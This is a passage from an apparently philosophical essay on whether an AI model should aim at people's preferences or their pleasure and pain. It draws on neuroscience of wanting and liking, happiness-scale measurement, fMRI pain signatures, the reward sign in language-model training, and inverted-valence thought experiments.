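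Heath's most famous patient, known as B-19, pressed his button eagerly. Heath wrote that the stimulation caused "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", but did not quote the patient saying it felt good. The stimulation also made him want sex more and did not substitute for it. The treatment was partly an attempt to change his sexual orientation, which doctors now recognise as unethical.

In a more recent study, patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to "wanting", usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. When doctors first switched it on for one man, he remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral, and he went the next day.

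*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged for someone to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back each time. Later, she also had attacks of anxiety when she used it. Her case shows how much a person's actions can differ from what they ask for. It is not a clear case of wanting without pleasure, because the stimulation seems to have been erotic.

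Single cases like these, often described in the experimenters' words, are weak evidence about how pleasure works. Evidence from Parkinson's patients is broader. Berridge reports that at least 15% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate certain dopamine receptors develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping. The patients with compulsions do not seem to enjoy these activities more than before, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

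### Several candidates for the preference

Berridge also distinguishes the "wanting" that dopamine drives from cognitive wanting, which is based on memories and on beliefs about what an action will achieve. "Wanting" often comes in bursts when something reminds a person of the reward. The woman with the electrode may have been expressing a cognitive want when she asked others to keep the device from her, and "wanting" when she demanded it back. "Liking" is a third candidate, since she may have enjoyed some of the stimulation.

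A scanner that measured all three perfectly would show an assistant how strong each one was, but not which of them was her preference. Most people would choose her cognitive wants, which seems right for addiction but is less convincing as a general rule. The rats that were short of salt had only bad memories of it, so a purely cognitive system would have kept them away from what they needed. Berridge notes that people who are short of salt for the first time may feel slightly ill without craving it until they come across something salty. An assistant that followed only their cognitive wants could miss their need for salt.

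The assistant could follow "liking" instead, but its target would then be close to a hedonic one. Choosing among the three, or deciding how to weigh them, requires a normative assumption, and better measurements would help only after someone had made it.

### Desire as a functional state

Many philosophers would deny that wanting must involve feeling. On Robert Stalnaker's version of functionalism, which Smithies quotes, a person desires something if they tend to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines beliefs in turn by how they combine with desires to produce action. On Timothy Schroeder's 2004 theory, roughly, a creature desires something if its brain treats that thing as a reward and learns accordingly. Schroeder allows that a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires.

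Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply theories of this kind to machines in *AI Wellbeing*. They consider language agents, which combine a language model with a memory that stores goals, plans and observations as text. Several leading theories of belief and desire imply that such agents have both. They argue that if satisfying desires is good for whoever has them, some existing AI systems may have lives that go well or badly, even if those systems are not conscious.

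If desires are functional states, explaining them is one of the easy problems of consciousness. A preference target would then avoid the hard problem except where people want something that concerns feelings, as Fiona does for her father. An observer would still have to work out which desires a person has, which is difficult because wants must be separated from mistakes and beliefs.

Radio Man is awkward for Stalnaker's definition, which implies that he wants radios to be on. Heathwood adds an imaginary chess player that always tries to win but is never pleased by winning or bothered by losing. He compares this player to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and thinks winning does the player no good. A functionalist can reply that these states are too simple, because ordinary desires also direct attention, shape plans and change what a person learns. If Radio Man's interest in radios did all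 this, it would look much more like a desire. It is harder to say whether it would matter if he still felt nothing about them.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

The Vulcans that Chalmers imagines in *Reality+* (2022) raise this question. They are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or any other positive or negative emotion. The name comes from *Star Trek*, but his definition is stricter, since Spock does have some emotions. Chalmers's Vulcans see, hear and think, and they may want to advance science or help those around them, though success brings them no joy.

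Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. But he would sacrifice five zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly like people but have no experience, to save one human. He concludes that any kind of consciousness is enough to make a being matter morally.

Smithies replies that destroying a rainforest to shorten a commute would be monstrous too, even though nothing is good or bad for a rainforest from its own point of view. The comparison is not wholly convincing, because a Vulcan could ask us to spare her so that she can finish a proof, and the wrong seems to lie in ignoring her, although a zombie could make the same request.

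Smithies also argues more generally from an imagined creature, the Blob, which drifts along the seabed having sensations and thoughts but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. It is hard to see how anything could be good for the Blob, so consciousness alone doesn't seem to be enough. Pursuing goals might distinguish Vulcans from the Blob, but it doesn't distinguish them from zombies, which pursue goals too. Smithies concludes that nothing can be good for a being unless it can feel positively or negatively about things, which excludes the Blob, zombies and Vulcans.

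A defender of Vulcans could say that consciousness and goals matter only together, perhaps because a Vulcan consciously judges that her work is worthwhile. Smithies answers that a belief about value can only pass on reasons that come from elsewhere. Anyone who thinks moral beliefs can provide reasons without feeling will reject this answer, and the dispute remains open.

The dispute also arises for a preference target when its designers ask whose preferences it covers. If it covers Vulcans (conscious beings without feelings about things) but not zombies (beings without consciousness), the system has to identify which beings are conscious, and if it excludes Vulcans too, which beings have feelings about things. Only a target that counts the goals of zombies avoids both questions. The choice makes little practical difference for adult humans, because nobody seriously doubts that they are conscious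 and feel drawn to things.

### Reducing pleasure to desire

Some philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire. Heathwood argued in 2007 that a sensation is pleasant when the person feeling it wants to be feeling it at that moment, for its own sake. This would explain how a warm bath and a piece of music can both be pleasant although they feel nothing alike. In a 2019 paper, he specified that the relevant desire is genuine attraction. When someone is attracted to something and believes it is happening, they take pleasure in it.

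If our desires make sensations pleasant or unpleasant, then pleasure is one part of what a preference target already covers. In the last mile of a marathon, Ana wants the burning in her legs to stop and also wants to finish. On this view, the first desire makes the burning unpleasant, so it matters to both a pleasure target and a preference target. Her desire to finish matters to a preference target whether or not she enjoys the race.

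The rats without dopamine seem to be a counterexample, because they reacted to sugar as if they liked it but did nothing to get it. They would refute the reduction if wanting were just a disposition to pursue things. Heathwood can answer that attraction is a different state from this disposition, and that the rats' lip-licking was a sign of it. This saves the reduction, but then an observer cannot infer the relevant desires from what an animal seeks. A functionalist could accept the answer and define attraction by some other role, such as whatever role the hotspots play.

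If pleasure consists of desire, as the reduction claims, then pleasure is felt if desire is felt and functional if desire is functional, so the hard problem arises for both targets or for neither. The argument that preferences are the easier target in principle requires desire to be functional and pleasure to be felt, so it is incompatible with the reduction. In the table, a state is "felt" if nobody could be in it without the capacity for experience, and "functional" if it consists entirely in what it does.

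| | Pleasure is felt | Pleasure is functional |
|---|---|---|
| **Desire is felt** | The hard problem arises for both targets. | It arises for the preference target, because only beings with feelings have desires. It does not arise for the hedonic target. |
| **Desire is functional** | It arises for the hedonic target. It arises for the preference target only when people want something about feelings, or when the target covers only conscious beings. | It arises for neither target, unless designers decide that only conscious beings count. |

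## Putting pleasure and pain to the same test

Behaviour provides plenty of evidence about pleasure and pain, whether or not they raise the hard problem. Someone with toothache says it hurts, chews on the other side and pays a dentist. An assistant with a hedonic target can learn from this behaviour, and it can ask Ana how her run felt. To interpret her answer, it needs an assumption about how feelings lead to reports, just as it needed one about how wants lead people to silence alarms.

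### Feelings in what people say and do

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether the numbers people give for their feelings predict what they do next. They used surveys that followed people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for 20 to 34 years, with about 700,000 observations. People rated their satisfaction with their home, relationship, job or health, and Kaiser and Oswald checked who moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the following year. The likelihood of each rose in a nearly straight line as the matching rating fell.

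In nine of twelve comparisons, this one rating predicted people's actions better than a set of facts such as income, education and number of children. The margins were often small. For example, a model using the rating explained 9.1% of the variation in whether Germans moved house, compared with 8.9% for a model using the other facts.

This is good evidence that the numbers aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they measure feelings. A tenant may be dissatisfied with a flat because it is far from work, yet feel comfortable in it. Kaiser and Oswald accept that nobody can check a feeling directly, and treat leaving as a clear signal of dissatisfaction. This assumes that people tend to leave what makes them feel bad.

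People sometimes choose the option they expect to make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours. The two answers usually matched, but the differences were systematic. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped to explain their choices.

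An assistant that inferred feelings from choices alone would therefore often be right, but would sometimes mistake ambition for enjoyment. It could reduce such errors by asking both questions, as the researchers did. However, the study asked people to predict their feelings about imaginary situations, so it compares choices with expected happiness rather than actual happiness.

The match may be closer when people are choosing between sensations and little else affects the choice. Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated pleasures and displeasures on a common scale. Their later choices tended to produce the highest total.

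### Rating experience as it happens

Because forecasts and memories of feelings can both be wrong, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued for measuring experience moment by moment. One method is experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random times to report what they are doing and how they feel. Because the times are random, the average of a person's answers estimates how they felt on average that day, without requiring them to remember the whole day.

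In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by one degree. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. People seemed to remember how the pain ended better than how long it lasted. An assistant with a hedonic target would choose the shorter trial for them.

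Kahneman compared whole episodes by adding up their moments, as Edgeworth had hoped to do with his hedonimeter. But a pain rated 8 may not be twice as bad as a pain rated 4. In 1997, Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin proposed using judgements about duration to work out how much worse one rating is than another. If one minute at 8 is as bad overall as two minutes at 5, then 8 should count for twice as much as 5. Someone has to make that judgement, and the method assumes that a minute of pain counts equally wherever it comes in an episode. Ana might think instead that a painful last mile matters less if it ends at the finishing line.

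Kahneman later "gave up on happiness", in the words of UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index*. He had come to think that people want to be satisfied with their lives more than they want pleasant moments. This is reason to doubt that people would choose a hedonic target, but it does not make the pleasure or pain of a moment harder to measure.

### The dispute over happiness scales

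Comparisons between groups of people also depend on how we score their answers. Surveys often ask whether people are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". In one hypothetical town, everyone answers "pretty happy". In another, 60% answer "very happy" and 40% "not too happy". If we score the three answers 0, 0.5 and 1, the first town averages 0.5 and the second 0.6. But if being pretty happy is closer to being very happy than to being not too happy, its score might be 0.7, which would make the first town happier on average. We have no reason from the survey to prefer either set of scores.

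Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show how general this problem is. Economists often assume that happiness x follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and variance σ². Replacing every x with eˣ keeps all individuals in the same order, but the group's average becomes

e^(μ + σ²/2)

A group with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 is happier on the first scale than a group with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2, but less happy on the second, where the exponents are 1.5 and 1.8. A suitable stretch of this kind can reverse any such comparison unless the variances are exactly equal. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them, using transformations they consider plausible. The working-paper version, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, covers the effects of marriage, children and disability,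 among others.

How worrying this is depends on how unevenly people really use the scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure unevenness by the gaps between neighbouring answers:

C = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation

C is 0 if the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole scale. In the example of the two towns, the averages are equal when "pretty happy" scores 0.6. The gaps are then 0.6 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, so C is 0.2. If "pretty happy" scores above 0.6, C rises and the first town has the higher average.

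In their experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that most people use scales almost evenly. They reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals. About 60% of the results can be reversed if any order-preserving scores are allowed, but only about 25% can be reversed if the scores are limited to a plausible degree of unevenness. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. For example, the estimated income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially even under plausible scales.

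That weakness matters more to an assistant than to many researchers. To decide whether finishing a marathon is worth Ana's miserable mornings, the assistant has to know how bad the mornings are relative to how good the finish is, not just that one is bad and the other is good. But much of this uncertainty is about how people use numbers, which further experiments can study.

### A brain signature for pain

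Researchers can also look for feelings in the brain. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, applied heat to the left forearms of 20 people in a brain scanner and had them rate the pain. An algorithm then learned how much weight to give activity in each small region of the brain to predict the ratings. If x is the activity in a region and w its weight, the score for a scan is

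S = Σ wx

with the sum running over all the regions. The team tested the resulting pattern, or signature, on 33 new people in a different scanner. It correctly identified 93% of the painful conditions and 93% of the painless ones. When the team compared a painful and a painless condition in the same person, the painful one always scored higher. The score also helped to predict ratings after the team had allowed for temperature, so it seems to reflect more than the heat on the skin.

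The next test involved 40 people who still felt intensely rejected after a break-up. In 95% of them, painful heat produced a higher score than a photograph of the former partner. With a fixed cut-off, however, the signature wrongly classified the photograph as painful in 27%. Finally, the team gave 21 people the opioid remifentanil, which cut the score by 53% at its peak, whether or not they knew they were receiving it.

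Later studies extended these results. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports that the signature distinguished pain or discomfort in internal organs from a comparison condition with 87 to 100% accuracy. *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* reports that the signature also responds to knee pain in people with osteoarthritis, and that this response falls somewhat when they take the painkiller naproxen. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used scans of 1,046 people to study why the same stimulus hurts some people more than others. They found brain responses that tracked these differences for laser heat, contact heat and pressure.

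The signature is less specific than these results suggest. In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*, Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021) found that it also responded when people struggled to breathe through a resistance, and even when they tapped their fingers against their thumb. The team could not compare these responses with responses to pain in the same people. They conclude that such scores measure processes in the nervous system that contribute to pain, not pain itself.

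A more basic difficulty is that a placebo may lower pain ratings without lowering the signature's score. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) gave people an inert cream and told them it was an effective painkiller. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for painful heat fell from 0.183 to 0.129. But in scans of 392 people, the signature's score did not fall, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by 23 to 1. The score did fall for a second signature, which researchers had trained to predict the differences in pain ratings that neither the stimulus nor the first signature could explain.

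If the cream made people feel less pain, the first signature misses part of what they feel. If they felt the same pain and only reported less, the signature may be more accurate than the reports. But researchers trained the signature to match reports, so they need another reason to trust it when the two disagree. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues think that placebos mainly change how people evaluate pain, not how the nervous system processes signals of harm. That view fits the evidence from both signatures, but it doesn't settle how far a change in evaluation is a change in feeling.

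*Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on 409 people from 16 placebo studies. In some studies, the experimenters had also secretly reduced the painful stimulus beforehand, so that the placebo seemed to work. In those studies, greater relief correlated more strongly with lower scores on the first signature. So the disagreement between reports and signature depends partly on how people came to expect relief.

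A hedonic target also requires a measure of how bad a pain feels, which can differ from how strong it is. Rawlette describes patients who, after taking morphine or having a lobotomy, still feel the sensation of pain but no longer find it bad. Most experiments cannot separate intensity from unpleasantness. In the placebo study, people's ratings of the two were almost perfectly correlated, so a signature trained on one would have largely matched the other.

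More scans would help with some of these problems. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, the two signatures together explain about a quarter of the variation in single pain ratings, but 89% after averaging over 25 trials. Averaging removes noise, but it cannot settle which evidence to trust when reports, scans and faces disagree. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports another such disagreement, in which existing pain signatures failed to predict how much pain people showed in their faces.

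### Beings who cannot report

Newborns, unlike adults, cannot tell researchers when a measure seems wrong. In *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020) pressed a fine point against the feet of 37 newborns and ten adults. The adults rated the stronger of the two forces used on the babies as mildly painful. The first signature appeared in both groups, but the second appeared only in the adults.

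Whether the babies felt pain depends on whether the shared pattern is enough for it or whether the missing one is essential. To answer, we need a linking law, which we can write as

v = L(s)

where s is the state of a brain or other system and v is the valence of its experience. The weights in the pain signature are a rough attempt at part of L for healthy adults, and researchers chose them by assuming that adults' reports are roughly accurate. Using them for newborns assumes that the same law holds for a brain that develops further before anyone can ask.

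This assumption is reasonable for newborns, whose brains resemble those of adults in many ways. It may be less safe for Fiona's father, because dementia changes the brain. If researchers had scanned him while he could still describe his pain, they could have fitted the weights to him, but they would still have to assume that the pattern means the same thing now. Wager and colleagues warn that a signature cannot rule out pain that arises in an unusual way, so a low score would not prove that he is comfortable.

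The weights are useless for a shrimp or an octopus, because their nervous systems have no matching regions. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* recommends that researchers study what they can measure in animals, such as facial expressions, hormones and heart rate. It acknowledges that animals' feelings remain inaccessible, and that this is largely true of human feelings too. These measurements can be evidence for or against an animal being in pain, but only given a law that links them to pain and applies to bodies unlike ours.

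Even among adults, outside observation cannot strictly rule out the law v = −L(s). Under that law, other people enjoy toothache even as they groan and call the dentist. The two explanations of Ben's smoking also differed only in sign. But each of us knows how our own toothache feels, and Rawlette argues that we observe the badness of such pain directly. That seems to fix the sign for the person who has the toothache. To apply it to anyone else, we have to assume that similar brains have similar feelings.

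### A law for every kind of mind

Valence realists at the Qualia Research Institute have tried to state a law of valence without referring to human brain regions. In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Mike Johnson proposed that an experience is more pleasant the more symmetrical its mathematical structure is. He meant this as an account of what pleasantness is, not just what tends to accompany it, so it should apply to octopuses and machines as well.

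Nobody knows how to write down the whole structure of an experience, so researchers need a substitute to test the idea. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, also of the institute, suggested in *Quantifying Bliss* (2017) that they treat brain activity as a combination of waves, like the notes in a chord. They could then calculate how harmonious the waves are and compare the result with people's reports of how good they feel.

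*Principia Qualia* and *Quantifying Bliss* make predictions but offer no evidence like the trials of the pain signature. The first presents its law as a hypothesis, and the second describes an analysis still to be carried out. Deep sleep and some epileptic seizures are apparent counterexamples, because brain activity is very regular in both and neither seems blissful. Johnson could answer that the symmetry has to be in the experience, and that these states may involve little or no experience. But then researchers would need another linking law, relating the regularity of brain activity to the symmetry of experience.

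Even if the method predicted the reports of thousands of people, it would still be calibrated on people. Its advantage would be a short law that does not mention humans specifically, which is a better candidate for extending beyond them than a list of weights for the human brain. But we could not check the extension to an octopus, for example, because an octopus cannot give us reports.

### Language models

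Calibration fails most plainly with language models, which produce fluent reports of feelings for reasons quite different from ours. A model learns to write about feelings from text by people who have them, and developers then train it to describe itself in particular ways. Developers could train one copy to say it is content and another to say it is suffering, without knowing whether the training had changed how either copy felt, if either feels anything.

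It is tempting to use the training reward instead, and to suppose that a high score is pleasant and a low one unpleasant. The mathematics gives no support for this. Let r be the score for an answer and g the adjustment to the model that would make that answer more likely. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, training changes the model by the average of r × g over the answers it might give. Since the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, the average of g alone is zero. If we add a constant k to every score, then

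average of (r + k)g = average of rg + k × average of g = average of rg

Scores of 1 and 3 therefore have the same average effect on the model as scores of −3 and −1. Reward models that learn from comparisons have no natural zero either, because only differences between scores affect their predictions. So we can't tell from a reward's sign whether anything feels good.

The model also usually finishes its answer before the training program calculates the reward, and there may be no reward when people use the finished model. If the model has feelings while it writes, they might match the reward, be opposite to it or be unrelated to it. Human evolution is a partial parallel. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people enjoy listening to music and having sex with contraception, and many don't enjoy childbirth.

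Experiments on models give some information about whether they feel pleasure or pain, but don't settle the question. In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had models play a game for points, and told them that the best-scoring option came with a certain amount of pain. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. In a person, this would be good evidence of disliking pain, but a model might do it because it has learned how people in stories behave.

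In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported adding patterns that represent particular concepts to models' internal activity and asking the models whether they noticed anything. The best model correctly detected and named the concept about one time in five. So its reports were sometimes connected to its internal states, which partly answers the worry that such reports merely imitate human writing. The experiment doesn't show whether any internal states are pleasant, or which ones.

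### Arguing from the best explanation

A scientist might reply that we accept many things we can't observe, from electrons to the Earth's core, because they best explain what we do observe. Other people's pain seems to be one of them. I groan when my tooth hurts, and other people have similar bodies and groan in similar circumstances. The simplest explanation is that their teeth hurt too. A law that made pain bad for me but pleasant for everyone else would need an exception that explains nothing. Our own case already fixes one sign, so simplicity favors one explanation more strongly here than it did for Ben, where reversing every sign left an explanation almost as short.

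This is a strong argument for other adults and a fairly strong one for newborns and other mammals, but it weakens as the similarities disappear. A language model's training data contains sentences like "that hurts" written by people, which is another good explanation of why the model writes them. The argument also assumes that feelings help explain behavior. If physical processes would produce the same groans without any feeling, we can explain the groans without it, and the case for pain in others must rest on similarity alone.

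Functional theories of valence give feelings a causal role by definition, since they identify pain with a state that plays a certain role. That role is hard to specify. Rawlette describes how the surgeon Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. The sensors warned patients when they were damaging themselves, but the patients carried on. When Brand's team made the warning cause real pain in another part of the body, patients switched the system off. Rawlette concludes that a useful signal of harm has to feel bad. A functionalist can reply that the first signal lacked the role of pain, because patients could ignore it.

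Research on mood offers one candidate for the role. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) repeatedly asked people how happy they were while playing a gambling game, first in a laboratory and then in a study of 18,420 people on their phones. Happiness depended less on how much players had won than on whether they were doing better than expected. If pleasure consists in doing better than expected, reward has a natural zero after all, at the point where the result matches the expectation. An answer that scores 7 when the training program predicted 8 falls short by 1, and adding 100 to both numbers doesn't change the difference.

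Other functional theories lead to different conclusions. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward argued in 2019 that an unpleasant experience is in effect a command for less of itself. A low training score makes similar answers less likely, but it does so by changing the model after the answer, so it is unclear whether any state of the model contains such a command. Rutledge's data don't show which theory is right for machines, because in people, doing worse than expected and wanting a state to stop usually occur together.

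Illusionism, the view that consciousness as usually conceived does not exist, removes the gap between function and feeling in another way. According to Keith Frankish, who named the view, introspection misrepresents brain processes as having special inner qualities. Scientists then have to explain why we are so convinced that we have these qualities. On this view, people in pain are still in a real state that they hate, but there is no further quality for a linking law to connect to brain processes, so an observer who knew everything the brain does would know all there is to know about their pain.

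Many philosophers find this incredible, because how a pain feels seems to be the one thing we can't get wrong about it. François Kammerer raises a different problem. Suffering seems to matter because of how it feels, so illusionists need another account of why it matters. They can say that it always mattered because of its effects on us, including distress, disrupted plans and a desperate wish for it to stop. Scientists could look for all of these in a newborn or a language model without solving the hard problem. But a newborn has no plans to disrupt and lacks some of the brain activity that accompanies pain in adults. If there is no further fact about how a pinprick feels to the newborn, someone has to decide how much of the adult pattern an AI system should require before it counts the response as suffering.

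## Weighing the two problems against each other

Even with every measurement, an observer could still have to decide how much of the adult pattern counts as suffering, just as they could have to decide whether Ben's craving for cigarettes counts as something he wants. But experiments can narrow or close many of the other gaps. The table lists the main hidden variables, the kind of access that helps most with each, and the assumption an observer still needs.

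| Target | Hidden variable | Access that helps most | Assumption that closes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | What a person believes, as opposed to what they value | Experiments and questions can settle it for a rational person | Factual: some events, such as a fault in a weather app, don't change what money is worth to them |
| Preference | Whether raters missed a difference or didn't care about it | Experiments that give raters more time and information | Mostly factual: better-informed choices are closer to what they want |
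| Preference | Which behaviour is a mistake | Full knowledge of the brain rules out some answers, but behaviour alone rules out none | Normative: what counts as an error |
| Preference | What a person would want if better informed | Experiments, for small additions of information | Normative: which procedure to use, and in what order to present the facts |
| Preference | Which inner state is the preference | Full knowledge of the brain, which measures each candidate | Normative: which candidate counts |
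| Hedonic | How strongly an adult feels something | Experiments and questions, such as asking at random moments | Factual: people report roughly what they feel and use scales in similar ways |
| Hedonic | Whether another adult's experience is pleasant or unpleasant | Full knowledge of the brain, compared with one's own case | A linking law: similar brains have similar feelings |
| Hedonic | Whether a shrimp or a language model feels anything | No kind of access settles it | A linking law that holds for very different systems |
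| Hedonic | How good or bad a whole episode is | Questions about each moment | Normative: how the moments add up |
| Both | How one person's preference or feeling compares in strength with another's | Full knowledge of the brain may help | A common scale |

The hedonic rows also apply to a preference target whenever someone wants something about feelings, as Fiona does for her father.

For adults who can answer questions, experiments can settle much of what we need to know to use either target. The assumptions that remain are mostly normative for a preference target, while a hedonic target mostly needs a linking law between observations and feelings, which is a factual claim that no outsider can check. Which problem is deeper depends largely on which kind of assumption is worse to rely on.

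### Reversed wants and reversed feelings

One argument that the two problems are equally deep starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that reversing Ben's planner and reward function together does not change his behavior.

Goff's *You Can't be Both a Qualia Realist & a Moral Anti-Realist* describes a similar reversal of feelings. Inverted Ian lives in a world where pain attracts and pleasure repels. Eating hurts him terribly, and the pain makes him eat more. Being stabbed feels wonderful, and the pleasure makes him avoid knives. The case is related to an older puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, about someone who sees ripe tomatoes the way others see grass.

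Ian behaves exactly like us. Let v be how good things feel to an ordinary person, and let g be the process that turns feelings into behaviour. Now define a reversed process, h, that does with any feelings what g would do with their opposites, so that h(x) = g(−x). Then

h(−v) = g(v)

This argument is the proof about planners with the variables renamed. Speech is also behaviour, so Ian praises the meals even though they hurt him, and an assistant with a hedonic target would keep cooking them.

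People often tell Goff that evolution rules Ian out. He replies that if pain attracted and pleasure repelled, natural selection would have produced creatures like Ian. He still finds Ian absurd and asks why. Ian may be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, because "pain" means a state that makes people avoid things. Or Ian may be possible but irrational, because pain gives him a reason to stop eating and he keeps eating. A reader suggested that Ian is merely unfamiliar, like a tree with blue leaves. Only the first explanation would reassure the assistant. On the other two, Ian could exist and nobody could identify him by observing his behaviour.

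*The Pleasure Problem and the Spriggean Solution* tries to rule out such cases without defining feelings by behaviour. It starts from the fact that people who itch are disposed to scratch and people who are thirsty are disposed to drink. Laws of nature could explain this, but the paper argues that the link is stronger than a law. We can easily imagine lightning without thunder under different laws, but it is very hard to imagine a terrible itch with no urge to scratch. If the same is true of burns, nobody could feel one and be indifferent to it, let alone attracted to it.

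What people can imagine is weak evidence about what is possible, especially since they all have human brains. Even if the argument succeeds, it implies only that any creature in pain is disposed to avoid the pain, not the converse. We could therefore use it to infer whether a shrimp's feelings are pleasant or unpleasant, if it has any, but not whether it has feelings.

Defining pleasure by what people are disposed to do has its own problem. Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, describe Bob, who loses his job, breaks a toe and cries himself to sleep after his girlfriend leaves him. Bob has a twin whose day feels exactly the same, despair included, but who is disposed to prolong everything Bob is disposed to end. If pleasure is only a disposition, the twin has had a lovely day, which Pallies and Dietz find unintelligible. A functionalist can avoid this conclusion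 by holding that how a day feels is itself determined by function, so the two days could not feel alike. But that is a claim about all experience, not only pleasure, and it is much more controversial.

The analogy holds algebraically, because an observer cannot determine the sign of either Ben's wants or Ian's feelings from behaviour alone. The analogy is weaker in two other respects.

A person with toothache already knows that the pain is bad, whereas Ben has no equally good way to find out whether the craving or the guilt is the mistake. He may be as puzzled as his friends. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and argue that people's opinions of their own rationality depend on their history and on how the question is worded.

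The two reversals also differ in how seriously we should take them. A complete reversal of wants is as far-fetched as Ian's case, since it requires someone who skilfully works against all their own aims. But Ben's case requires reversing only his wants about cigarettes, and both versions of him resemble people we know. We have no comparable reason to suspect that people secretly enjoy toothache.

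Artificial minds may be different. Tomasik imagines one in which the emotional centre sends a signal whose sign is flipped before it reaches the motivational centre, so the mind pursues what makes it suffer. He compares this to a rigged election and thinks we should side with the voters, in this case the emotional centre. An engineer could find the flip by tracing the wires, but to conclude that the mind was suffering, they would have to assume that the signal before the flip was the feeling, which again requires a linking law.

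### Ordinary science and shared assumptions

If valence has a role in the brain, scientists can study it in the same way that functional theories of desire let them study preferences. This would weaken the case for a deeper hedonic problem, which usually starts from those theories. *On Valence*, by Carruthers, reports growing support for the idea that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions in people and animals, which lets a brain weigh hunger against fear. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature, rather than commanding more or less of an experience. If he is right, researchers who study how brains weigh options are already studying valence, and they would find it in most desires too. A critic can still ask why valence feels like anything, but the same question arises for desire if wanting has to be felt.

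A more practical argument is that people share enough assumptions about one another to make preferences easy to learn in most cases. We can tell without a theory that a man running after a bus wants to catch it, but we can also tell that a man who has shut his hand in a car door is in pain. Common sense fails to identify preferences when ordinary adults are in conflict with themselves, as Ben is, whereas it is reliable about the feelings of most adults and fails for beings unlike them. A hedonic target that covered only healthy adults would therefore have a fairly shallow problem. Its defenders rarely want to limit it that way, because the suffering of an infant or a hen seems to matter for the same reason as anyone else's.

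### Whether people can correct the system

A system may not need a perfect theory if people can tell it when it misreads them. Suppose the assistant concludes from Ana's alarm record that she would rather sleep, and stops waking her. She complains at breakfast, and it wakes her the next day.

Her complaint is more behaviour, so it cannot prove what she wants, but it can limit the damage. An assistant that stops when someone tells it to will not lock Ben's drawer for a year because of a mistaken theory, whichever theory that is.

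People can object to a hedonic target as well. Ana can say that the run was miserable, and she can notice some errors more easily than she could with a preference target, because pain is hard to overlook. A preference can go unsatisfied without anyone knowing. For example, someone who buys eggs and doesn't want the hens to suffer may never learn that they did.

The safeguard weakens when Ana says that she knows the run will feel awful and wants the assistant to wake her anyway. Under a preference target, her statement corrects the assistant's mistake about what she wants. Under a hedonic target, it is only evidence about how she will feel, so an assistant that already expected her to be miserable gains no new reason to obey. Designers could require it to obey, but their reason would be respect for Ana's decision, which is not part of the hedonic target. An idealised preference target has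 a milder version of this problem, because a system can attribute an objection to ignorance.

Tomasik considers a case of this kind, in which we can see that your neurons would, on the whole, accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but you refuse. He thinks we shouldn't force you, though he feels sorry for the neurons that miss the rides. He also gives two reasons for deference that someone who cared only about feelings could accept. An outsider may judge what you would enjoy less accurately than you do, and people who get used to overruling others may become resented or corrupt. Both are good reasons today, but the first would weaken as a system's predictions improved, and the second might not apply to a well-designed system.

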